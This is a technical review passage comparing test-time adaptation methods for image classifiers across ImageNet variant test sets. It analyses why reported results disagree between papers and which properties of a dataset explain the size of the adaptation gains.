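Both papers also give results for each corruption in ImageNet-C, which helps to narrow down the cause. The table compares the two sets of figures for ViT-B/16 (accuracy in percent, differences in points):

| Method | ImageNet-R, Sreeram and colleagues | ImageNet-R, Xu and colleagues | Median difference over 15 corruptions | Largest difference on one corruption |
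|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 59.5 | 59.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Tent | 62.2 | 63.9 | 0.1 | 5.6 (snow) |
| SAR | 62.2 | 63.3 | 0.2 | 18.6 (contrast) |
| DeYO | 65.9 | 68.7 | 0.2 | 67.7 (fog) |

The two papers report almost identical unadapted accuracies on ImageNet-C, so they very probably use the same trained weights. Both also use batches of 64. Tent's results agree to within 0.4 points on 14 of the 15 corruptions, so the learning rates probably match too, unless one group changed its rate for ImageNet-R. The cause is therefore probably something that affects only ImageNet-R.

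The numbers may differ because one paper computes the loss over all 1,000 outputs and the other over only the 200 for ImageNet-R's classes. Neither paper states which it used. This explanation would fit the pattern in the table, since the choice makes no difference on ImageNet-C, which has all 1,000 classes. Running Tent both ways would test it.

Results may also differ because the model had already adapted to other data before ImageNet-R. Xu and colleagues report evaluating on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch "sequentially", but don't say whether they restored the original weights between datasets. Han and colleagues showed that earlier adaptation can carry over by adapting a ViT to ten corruptions, then testing it on the other five without further updates. The unadapted model scored 50.1% on those five, Tent 50.5% and their own method, AWS, 58.9%. Tent's 0.4-point gain is too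 small to explain a 1.7-point disagreement, although a different sequence might produce a larger one.

The 0.3-point difference between the unadapted models on ImageNet-R remains unexplained. Sreeram and colleagues drop the incomplete last batch, but that removes only 48 of the 30,000 images and could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

Some papers may copy results from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. On ImageNet-Sketch, the results that Xu and colleagues list for Tent, CoTTA, SAR and FOA match those in the 2024 FOA paper by Niu and colleagues to the decimal, and most of the results that Han and colleagues list match too. The matching results in these three papers may therefore come from a single set of experiments.

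The large differences on single corruptions probably have another cause, which may be that small differences between runs greatly change the accuracy of a method close to collapse. DeYO collapsed on fog in only one of the two studies, and SAR scored 64.3% on low-contrast images in one and 45.7% in the other. Sreeram and colleagues used a single seed because they consider variation between seeds negligible, but that may not be true for methods close to collapse.

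Han and colleagues' own ImageNet-C results are harder to compare. Their supervised ViT scores 83.6% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for the model in Niu and colleagues' FOA experiments. On low-contrast images, it scores 8.6% before adaptation, compared with 32.6% in the other two papers. Han and colleagues also ran the 15 corruptions one after another without restoring the weights, using a learning rate of 0.0001. Tent raised accuracy on fog from 42.3% to 49.7%, but in the other papers Tent's accuracy on fog fell to about 2%. The model, the protocol and possibly the learning rate all differ, so it is unclear from these results which difference prevented the collapse.

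### Learning rates and the number of steps

In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much a method's settings affect its results. They ran Tent and SHOT on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, with different learning rates and numbers of gradient steps per batch. With Gaussian noise, poor settings lowered Tent's score by up to 59.2 points and SHOT's by up to 64.4. They saw the same sensitivity with every type of corruption.

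Users normally have no labels for choosing good settings, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether having labels would solve the problem. For each batch, they let the method take up to 50 steps, used the true labels to pick the version of the model that did best on that batch, and started the next batch from that version. Accuracy improved over the first few batches and then fell quickly. The best version for one batch may do badly on later ones, and the effects of these choices accumulate.

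They then compared methods in two ways. In the episodic runs, they used labels to choose the number of steps for each batch. In the "online" runs, the updates accumulated, and they also searched for the best combination of learning rate and number of steps. Because the labels helped to choose the settings, the results estimate what each method could achieve at best. These are some of them (accuracy in percent):

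| Method | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online | CIFAR-10.1, episodic | CIFAR-10.1, online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tent | 29.7 | 38.1 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| SAR | 29.4 | 40.9 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| SHOT | 32.0 | 37.6 | 88.2 | 85.2 |
| MEMO | 18.7 | 0.6 | 89.2 | 85.8 |

The unadapted model scored 17.6% on ImageNet-C and 87.2% on CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected test photographs for CIFAR-10, similar to ImageNet-V2 for ImageNet. Restoring the weights after each batch lowered Tent's score on ImageNet-C by more than eight points but kept MEMO from collapsing. A paper that applies the same reset rule to every method can therefore put some at a disadvantage.

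On CIFAR-10.1, Tent lost about five points even when its settings were chosen using labels. BN adaptation alone scored 81.0%, so most of the loss probably comes from replacing the BN statistics, which happens before the first gradient step. Episodic MEMO and SHOT gained 2.0 and 1.0 points, but a user without labels might get neither gain.

Results also differed across papers when methods were tuned with labels. Tent's accuracy of 38.1% on ImageNet-C is below the 42.9% that Sreeram and colleagues measured on ResNet-50 with default settings, although the unadapted accuracies differ by only 0.6 points.

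Zhao and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-A, and neither did Yu and colleagues in their 2023 benchmark. Most of the evidence on these four test sets comes from papers that propose a method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. The comparison by Sreeram and colleagues and the two large studies of CLIP are exceptions.

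### The model before adaptation

The choice of trained model can change both the final accuracy and the gain from adaptation. Zhao and colleagues saved versions of a ResNet-26 at different stages of training and adapted each one to CIFAR-10-C. Versions that were more accurate on the corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards. SHOT sometimes lowered the accuracy of the weakest versions.

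Training with AugMix or a similar technique, PixMix, raised accuracy on corrupted images but reduced the gain from adaptation. Fully trained models with these techniques still had the highest accuracy after adaptation. Reporting only gains would therefore make them look worse than they are, while reporting only final accuracy would credit the adaptation method with improvements that came from training. Augmentation does not always reduce the gain, however. In Schneider and colleagues' results on ImageNet-R, BN adaptation improved accuracy slightly less with AugMix than with ordinary training, but more with DeepAugment.

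### Image order and batches of one

Image order matters little in the usual shuffled streams unless the model is close to collapse, but it matters much more when similar classes arrive together. Zhao and colleagues built streams of ordinary CIFAR-10 images with uneven mixtures of classes. In the most uneven streams, the unadapted model scored 92.2%, Tent 23.7% and BN adaptation 22.2%. In the least uneven, BN adaptation scored 81.8%, still 11.7 points below the unadapted model. The images were unaltered, so the whole loss came from the mixture of classes.

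In the extreme case of a one-image batch, BN subtracts each channel's own average over that image, so after the learned scale and shift, the channel's average output equals the shift, β, for every image. The layer preserves the pattern of strong and weak positions but removes information about how strongly the channel responded overall. ResNet-50 keeps some of this information through connections that bypass the BN layers. Blending in the training statistics avoids most of the problem.

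Entropy methods can run on single images if the model has layer normalisation, but smaller batches mean more updates. ImageNet-R's 30,000 images make 468 full batches of 64, or 30,000 batches of one. If the learning rate stays the same, the weights can move up to 64 times as far with single images. Han and colleagues scale the learning rate with the batch size, which would reduce their rate of 0.0001 to about 0.0000016 for single images.

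Some losses also lose their protection against collapse. With one image, the two entropies in SHOT-IM's loss are equal, so they cancel and the model receives no gradient. Xu and colleagues use the same two terms with weights of 1.4 and 0.8. For a single image with entropy H, their loss becomes

1.4H − 0.8H = 0.6H

which is plain entropy minimisation, with nothing to keep the predictions spread over the classes.

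Feature statistics become less useful too, which fits FOA's near-zero gain on single drawings.

### Streams that mix several test sets

In *MoETTA*, Fan and colleagues mix ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A in one stream. This is a demanding test for methods that estimate a single correction for all images. If the stream contains every image, with all 15 corruptions at one severity, it has about 838,000 images, and ImageNet-C dominates the overall accuracy:

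| Test set | Images | Share of the stream | Effect of a 10-point gain on overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-C | 750,000 | 89.5% | 8.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,900 | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 3.6% | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.9% | 0.1 |

A method could lose 20 points on ImageNet-A and offset the loss by gaining about 0.2 points on ImageNet-C. Reporting accuracy separately for each set, or averaging the four sets with equal weight, would reveal the loss.

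### Adaptation under time limits

Sreeram and colleagues also tested what happens when the next batch does not wait for the update. In their strictest test with ResNet-50, a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, just enough time for the unadapted model to classify it. A slower method can hold one batch in memory, but a newer batch replaces it if the method is still busy. Lost batches count as zero, so the useful accuracy is

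share of batches classified × accuracy on those batches

On ImageNet-R, Tent classified 41.5% of the batches and had an accuracy of 41.1% on those, which gives a useful accuracy of 17.0%. The unadapted model achieved 36.1%. Tent would have needed an accuracy of about 87% on the batches it classified to match that.

The table shows useful accuracy on ImageNet-R with ResNet-50, in percent, for different intervals between batches:

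| Method | 39.9 ms | 79.8 ms | 112.8 ms | 159.6 ms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unadapted | 36.1 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| BN adaptation | 37.4 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| NEO | 38.8 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Tent | 17.0 | 34.5 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| ETA | 18.1 | 35.8 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| CMF | 11.4 | 23.0 | 32.8 | 46.0 |
| SAR | 8.6 | 17.4 | 24.7 | 34.8 |

CMF is the most accurate method when there is no time limit, but it is less accurate than no adaptation until it has about four times the unadapted model's processing time. NEO and BN adaptation add almost no delay and are more accurate than the unadapted model at every interval.

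In a second test, late predictions lose value gradually. A prediction delayed by d milliseconds counts for

1 / (1 + d/(T − 39.9))

where T is the response time at which it loses half its value. With T = 50 milliseconds, Tent's delay of about 57 milliseconds reduces the value of each prediction to roughly 15%, and its score on ImageNet-R falls to 6.4%. With T = 1,000, it scores 39.7%, above the unadapted model again.

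In the third test, which limits the total extra computing time, the result can depend on whether a method keeps the training statistics of the BN layers. With one second of extra time on ImageNet-R, Tent adapted on about 18 batches and then scored 0.5% on the rest, no better than random guessing among 200 classes. Tent had discarded the training statistics, and 18 batches were too few to build reliable replacements. Sreeram and colleagues checked this explanation with ETA on the brightness corruption. Under the same limit, ETA scored 1.6% as designed and 66.5% when it kept the training statistics.

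Results under time limits also depend on the device. Sreeram and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C with batches arriving as fast as each device could classify them without adaptation. Tent's useful accuracy was 41.3% on a GPU and 24.0% on a Raspberry Pi 5, although its accuracy without a time limit was the same on both.

### What a result must state

Two adaptation results are comparable only if both papers give these details:

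- the trained weights and image preprocessing, with the unadapted accuracy on the same images
- the learning rate, the number of steps per batch, and the data used to choose them
- the batch size, the order of the images, and when the method restores the original weights
- whether the scored predictions come before or after the update
- the source of any BN statistics, including those used after adaptation stops
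- for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, whether the loss and the final prediction use 200 or 1,000 outputs
- the accuracy on each test set over several seeds, with any figures copied from other papers marked
- any time limit, the device, and how late predictions count

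## What separates the four test sets from ImageNet-C

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across test sets, because a model that misclassifies 82% of the images has more to gain than one that misclassifies 37%. Dividing the gain by the unadapted model's error rate adjusts for this. If a is the accuracy before adaptation and b the accuracy after it, both in percent, the share of errors removed is

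(b − a) / (100 − a)

This is a net figure, since adaptation corrects some errors and introduces others.

Sreeram and colleagues ran the same models and methods on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, so the figures for all three can come from one source. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, Tent raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.2% to 42.9%, removing 30% of the errors (24.7 of a possible 81.8 points). The table shows the percentage of errors that adaptation removed when it had no time limit. A negative number means adaptation added errors.

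| Model and method | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, NEO | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, BN adaptation | 16.6 | 5.4 | −1.5 |
| ResNet-50, Tent | 30.2 | 9.2 | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50, CMF | 37.8 | 15.4 | −0.7 |
| ViT-B/16, NEO | 8.3 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| ViT-B/16, Tent | 10.0 | 6.8 | −1.4 |
| ViT-B/16, CMF | 30.3 | 16.7 | −3.6 |

For every method, the gain in accuracy is largest on ImageNet-C and smallest on ImageNet-V2. Dividing the gain by the accuracy that ResNet-50 loses relative to ordinary photographs of the same classes doesn't change the order. Tent recovers 43% of that loss on ImageNet-C, about 10% on ImageNet-R and none on ImageNet-V2.

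The figures for the other two test sets come from other experiments. On ImageNet-Sketch, Tent removed 7% of ViT-B/16's errors, about the same share as on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, it removed 0.2% of ResNet-50's errors and increased RVT*-small's errors by 11%. Robust pseudo-labelling removed 10% of EfficientNet-L2's errors on ImageNet-A, compared with 26% on ImageNet-R.

Five properties of the test sets might explain this pattern: whether all images shift in the same way, whether the shift is in texture and other local detail, how much room the model has to improve, how accurate its first predictions are, and whether all classes occur equally often.

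### Whether all images shift in the same way

BN adaptation applies one correction per channel to every image in a batch. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, describe the shift that suits it best. Let xᵢ be the grid of activations that image i produces in one channel. In the ideal case, the shift changes these to

x′ᵢ = a·xᵢ + b

with the same a and b for every image and every position in the grid. Such a shift changes only the channel's mean and variance, so BN adaptation reverses it exactly. If a and b differ between images, a single correction can't suit them all.

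Schneider and colleagues tested this by shuffling ImageNet-C to mix its corruptions and severities. BN adaptation had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.5 points with one corruption and severity at a time, but it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 38.9% to 39.1%, on the mixed images. The corruptions were the same in both experiments, so this is strong evidence that BN adaptation's gain on ImageNet-C depends on a systematic shift.

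They also tested ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. It has 313 classes, of which 109 clearly match ImageNet classes. The table compares BN adaptation with two versions of ResNet-50 that have no BN layers. One uses group normalisation, and the other, Fixup, replaces normalisation with a careful choice of starting weights. Accuracy is in percent:

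| ResNet-50 version | Mixed ImageNet-C | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BN, unadapted | 38.9 | 21.8 | 36.2 |
| BN, adapted | 39.1 | 24.0 | 40.1 |
| Group normalisation | 42.7 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Fixup | 43.2 | 28.5 | 35.0 |

On mixed ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, the models without BN beat the adapted BN model by at least 3.6 points. On ImageNet-R, however, the adapted model was the best of the four. This supports treating the shift in ImageNet-R as partly systematic, even though its images have many different styles. The renditions may have more in common with each other than the corruptions do. For example, many of them have flatter colours than photographs, whereas noise and blur have opposite effects, since noise adds fine detail and blur removes it.

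ObjectNet fits the explanation less well. BN adaptation gained 2.2 points there, which is small but about ten times the gain on mixed ImageNet-C. The changes in angle and background vary from one photograph to the next, but the photographs may also share some differences from ImageNet's, such as indoor lighting.

Nado and colleagues provide further evidence that images can share a correction. They computed the BN statistics on the first batch of 500 images from each corruption and severity, then reused them for all later batches. Calibration was only slightly worse than when they recomputed the statistics for every batch. The benefit therefore comes mainly from what the images in a stream have in common.

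In their own test of mixed corruptions, with up to 19 types at once, BN adaptation still gave a lower calibration error than using the training statistics. This is compatible with the result on shuffled images, because a model can become better calibrated without classifying more images correctly.

Adaptation doesn't always produce a large gain, even when the same kind of shift affects every image. All the images in ImageNet-Sketch are black-and-white drawings, yet most methods remove a much smaller share of errors there than on ImageNet-C. Defocus blur also affects every image in its stream, but Sreeram and colleagues found that BN adaptation made ResNet-50 less accurate on that stream, perhaps because rescaling a channel can't restore lost detail.

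Test-time adaptation doesn't always need a systematic shift to help. MEMO and test-time prompt tuning learn from several views of a single image, which may be why they can improve accuracy on ImageNet-A.

### Whether the shift lies in local image statistics

Burns and Steinhardt propose that BN adaptation mainly corrects changes in local image statistics, such as texture, sharpness and contrast. Their argument starts from earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. If most channels respond to texture and style, their means and variances will mostly reflect those properties. Other researchers had shown that matching the BN statistics of two images can transfer the style of one to the other. BN adaptation may work similarly, moving the test images' features back towards the style of the training images.

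They give an example for each of the two statistics, the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose a classifier has learned that green suggests a frog, and the test images are all greener than the training images. Moderate greenness is then weak evidence of a frog, and subtracting the new mean corrects for this. Blur weakens the responses of a channel that detects edges, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal.

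This explanation predicts large gains on changes of style and little change on new photographs. To test it, Burns and Steinhardt ran BN adaptation with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-V2 and Stylized ImageNet, which gives ImageNet photographs the textures and styles of other images. They report relative gains, meaning the gain divided by the original accuracy:

| Test set | Unadapted (%) | BN adaptation (%) | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
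|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-C, all severities | 38.1 | 46.9 | 23% | 14% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 43% | 3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | −4% | −6% |

BN adaptation raised accuracy on Stylized ImageNet by 3.1 points, from 7.1% to 10.2%, so the adapted model still misclassified about nine images in ten. The relative gain makes this look like the method's greatest success only because the initial accuracy was so low. BN adaptation therefore helps somewhat with changes of style. The gain may be small partly because Stylized ImageNet contains a variety of styles, so the shift differs between images.

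The explanation predicts large gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, because their textures are very different from those of photographs, but the measured gains are modest. Renditions also change more than texture. A cartoon, for example, may exaggerate an animal's proportions, which matching the channel means can't correct.

The results with NEO suggest that corruptions and renditions affect the network in different places. NEO corrects only the final features, while BN adaptation corrects every BN layer. On ResNet-50, NEO removes 4.4% of the errors on ImageNet-R, close to BN adaptation's 5.4%. On ImageNet-C, it removes 4.9%, compared with 16.6% for BN adaptation. Correcting the inner layers seems to matter much more for corruptions, perhaps because they mainly change local detail.

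An experiment by Nado and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C also points to the inner layers. When they recomputed the statistics of only the last BN layer of a ResNet-20 and kept the training statistics in the others, the model did worse than with no adaptation. Correcting the last layer alone did not make up for the mismatches that had accumulated in the layers before it.

### When BN adaptation corrects the wrong thing

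BN adaptation can lower accuracy even when every image is changed in the same way, if the change affects only part of each image. Burns and Steinhardt blackened the borders of small images so that only the central quarter of each remained. BN adaptation lowered accuracy on these images from 65.0% to 52.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% for TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

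Their simplified example shows why. Suppose a channel has two positions, one in the centre of the image and one at the edge. The central value averages 2 for class A and 6 for class B, and the classifier chooses B when it exceeds 4. The edge value averages 4 for both classes, so the overall mean is also 4. A black border changes the edge value to 0 and lowers the overall mean to 2, but leaves the centre, which identifies the class, unchanged. BN adaptation shifts the mean back to 4, which raises class A's average central value from 2 to 4. The classifier now gets about half of the class A images wrong.

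Many drawings show an object in the middle of a blank page. The blank area could dominate the channel means in ImageNet-Sketch and in parts of ImageNet-R, causing BN adaptation to apply a correction that doesn't suit the object. This is conjecture, but cropping the blank margins before computing the statistics would test it.

BN adaptation can also respond to a harmless difference between training and test images. Networks are usually trained on randomly cropped or otherwise altered images, and the stored BN statistics reflect those alterations. Test images lack them, so their statistics differ even if the images come from the same source. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, BN adaptation lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8%. Accuracy returned to 94.8% when Burns and Steinhardt applied the training alterations to the images used to compute the statistics, but not to the images being classified.

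The same procedure helped on ImageNet-V2. These are the available results for BN adaptation with ResNet-50 on that test set:

| Experiment | Unadapted (%) | BN adaptation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nado and colleagues | 62.0 | 58.3 | −3.7 |
| Burns and Steinhardt | 63.2 | 60.9 | −2.3 |
| Burns and Steinhardt, with training alterations | 63.2 | 63.8 | +0.6 |
| Sreeram and colleagues | 63.2 | 62.6 | −0.6 |

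The 0.6-point gain may be sampling error, so it is weak evidence that BN adaptation can help on ImageNet-V2. The losses of 2.3 and 3.7 points are too large to be sampling error. However, Schneider and colleagues found almost no loss with large batches, so these losses may come from how the researchers computed the statistics.

Training alterations lowered BN adaptation's accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3% on ImageNet-C and from 10.2% to 8.4% on Stylized ImageNet, so they do not help with every kind of shift. A user would need to know which kind to expect before deciding whether to apply them.

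### What measurements of the features add

A more direct test would measure how far each test set moves the network's features. Schneider and colleagues did this for ImageNet-C using the Wasserstein distance, which describes how much it would take to turn one distribution into another. For one channel with normally distributed activations, the squared distance is

W² = (μₛ − μₜ)² + (σₛ − σₜ)²

where s marks the training statistics and t the test statistics. If halving the contrast changes a channel's mean from 2 to 1 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, W² is 1.25. They normalised the distances and averaged them over the layers of ResNet-50.

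Error rates were higher at larger distances, both before and after adaptation. Within a single type of corruption, a straight line fitted to the distances could predict accuracy to within 1 or 2 points on average. Across different corruptions in the same group, the prediction was off by 5 to 15 points. The distance is therefore more reliable for measuring the severity of a corruption than for comparing different kinds of shift.

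These measurements cover only ImageNet-C, and a large distance doesn't guarantee that adaptation will help. ImageNet-A's feature statistics also differ a good deal from the validation set's, but BN adaptation hardly helps there.

Nado and colleagues saw the same problem on ImageNet-A with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that the dataset's makers had not used to filter the photographs. BN adaptation raised accuracy from 1.80% to 1.87%, which is about five more photographs classified correctly out of 7,500. They suggest that the training statistics may not represent this unusual test set well. That may be true, but such a small gain is no evidence that new statistics help the model recognise the objects.

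Calibration changed much more, with the expected calibration error falling from 40.7 to 29.0 points. Since the model was wrong on about 98% of the photographs, nearly all of this change must come from lower confidence. BN adaptation evidently altered the features enough to lower the model's confidence in its wrong answers, but rarely enough to correct them. On ImageNet-V2, it also lowered the calibration error, from 8.5 to 6.5 points, while accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

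Nado and colleagues expected this loss of accuracy because, like Schneider and colleagues, they think the training statistics still suit ImageNet-V2.

The 2026 experiments of Sreeram and colleagues indirectly test newer models for a shared shift, since a gain from NEO suggests that a test set shifts the final features of many images in the same direction. NEO raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 1.0 on ImageNet-R, but lowered it by 0.05 on ImageNet-V2. On low-contrast images alone, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.6%, so much of the accuracy lost to low contrast seems to come from a shared shift. On Gaussian noise, the gain was less than one point, even though the noise also affects every image.

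The effect of BN adaptation depends on the model as well as the test set. Nado and colleagues found that it made an EfficientNet worse on ImageNet-C when the network had also been trained on 300 million additional images. Like the Instagram photographs in earlier experiments, these images may have included many patterns similar to the corruptions.

### Whether the model has room to improve

ImageNet-V2 has the highest unadapted accuracy of the three test sets that Sreeram and colleagues used, and the smallest gain. The share of errors removed on ImageNet-V2 is zero or negative. This measure adjusts for the number of errors, so having fewer errors to correct does not seem to explain the small gain.

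The brightness corruption provides a closer comparison. ResNet-50 starts at 59.1% accuracy on brightness and 63.2% on ImageNet-V2. Tent gained 8.3 points on brightness, eliminating 20% of the errors, but lost 0.3 points on ImageNet-V2. The result is similar for ViT-B/16, which starts at 77.7% on brightness and 75.5% on ImageNet-V2. ETA gained 2.6 points on brightness and lost 0.9 on ImageNet-V2, even though the model had slightly more errors to correct on ImageNet-V2.

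Some errors on ImageNet-V2 may be impossible to correct, for example because the photograph is ambiguous. But ordinary ImageNet photographs include ambiguous cases too, and they remain ambiguous when ImageNet-C changes their brightness. Uncorrectable errors may limit the gain on ImageNet-V2, but they can't explain why there is none.

This explanation fails on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 has 100 points of room to improve there, more than on any other test set, but BN adaptation and Tent each add only 0.2 points.

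### Whether the first predictions are good enough to learn from

Tent learns from a model's own predictions, but it can help even when few of them are right at the start. In the experiments of Sreeram and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.0% to 30.0% on Gaussian noise and from 2.6% to 31.3% on impulse noise. Starting accuracy may still matter on ImageNet-A, where all of ResNet-50's predictions are wrong at the start.

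Tent recomputes the BN statistics before it minimises entropy, so it learns from predictions made with the new statistics rather than from the unadapted model's. On impulse noise, recomputing the statistics alone raises accuracy from 2.6% to 16.7%. DenseNet-121 starts at a similar accuracy on ImageNet-A, 1.8%, but the same step adds only 0.07 points. Entropy minimisation therefore depends on the accuracy after this step, which is high enough to learn from on noisy images but not on ImageNet-A.

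Even so, more accurate initial predictions don't guarantee a larger gain from adaptation. ResNet-50 classifies 63% of ImageNet-V2 correctly and ViT-B/16 75%, far more than on severe corruptions, yet neither gains. EfficientNet-L2 starts with higher accuracy on ImageNet-A (83.5%) than on ImageNet-R (76.5%), but robust pseudo-labelling removed a much larger share of its errors on ImageNet-R.

Accurate predictions probably help only if the images also share a problem that one update can correct.

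### Whether the classes are balanced and complete

When the mix of classes changes, BN adaptation can shift the features as if the images themselves had changed. Burns and Steinhardt illustrate this with two equally common classes whose features are normally distributed around −2 and +2, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that separates them at zero is wrong 2.3% of the time. If seven eighths of the test images belong to the class at −2, the overall mean falls to −1.5. BN adaptation shifts this mean back to zero, which moves the common class from −2 to −0.5. The classifier now gets 31% of that class wrong, and its overall error rate rises to 27%, although the images within each class haven't changed.

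On CIFAR-10-C, BN adaptation raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% when the test images came from all ten classes. The adapted model's accuracy fell as the number of classes decreased, and dropped below 50% when the images all came from one class.

Most of the damage came from the deep layers, which respond to features of particular classes. When Burns and Steinhardt kept the training statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 BN layers, accuracy stayed high even with a single class. Keeping them in the first layers instead didn't help. The same approach might improve BN adaptation on ImageNet-R, although the difference between early and late layers was smaller on TinyImageNet-C.

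Missing classes may therefore reduce the gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but they don't explain why adaptation helps on some test sets and not others. Adaptation doesn't improve accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which has ten images of each of the 1,000 classes, but every method that changes ResNet-50's BN statistics or weights improves its accuracy on ImageNet-R, which lacks 800 of those classes.

Results on ViT-B/16 don't fit the explanation that missing classes are the main obstacle. If they were, gains should be clearly larger on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes almost evenly, than on ImageNet-R. Tent and SAR remove about 7% of the errors on each dataset, while DeYO removes 9% on ImageNet-Sketch and 16% on ImageNet-R.

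Comparing results on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R can't measure the effect of the classes missing from ImageNet-R, because the first contains drawings and the second a mix of renditions. Running the methods on ImageNet-C with all 1,000 classes, and again with only the 200 in ImageNet-R, would measure that effect because the corruptions would stay the same.

### How well each explanation fits

Two conditions together explain the differences among the five test sets better than any single property. For adaptation to help, the images must shift in a similar way, and a change to the network's existing features must be able to undo that shift. Most of ImageNet-C's corruptions meet both conditions when the test images have one type of corruption at a time. ImageNet-R partly meets them. The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch share a style but lack some of the detail the classifier relies on. The photographs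 in ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A are hard to classify for many different reasons.

The evidence for this combination is uneven. The test sets differ in several properties at once, and only the experiment with shuffled corruptions changed how uniform the shift was while keeping the type of image the same. That experiment tested BN adaptation, so it is weaker evidence about methods that also learn from predictions.

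The table shows the gain that each explanation would predict on its own. The last two rows give the share of errors that Tent removed, in percent, with a dash where there is no result:

| Explanation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images shift in the same way | Large | Moderate | Large | None | None |
| The shift lies in local image statistics | Large | Large | Large | None | None |
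| The model has room to improve | Large | Large | Large | Moderate | Large |
| The first predictions are accurate | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Large | None |
| Classes are balanced and complete | Large | Small | Large | Large | Small |
| Found with Tent, ResNet-50 | 30 | 9 | – | −1 | 0 |
| Found with Tent, ViT-B/16 | 10 | 7 | 7 | −1 | – |
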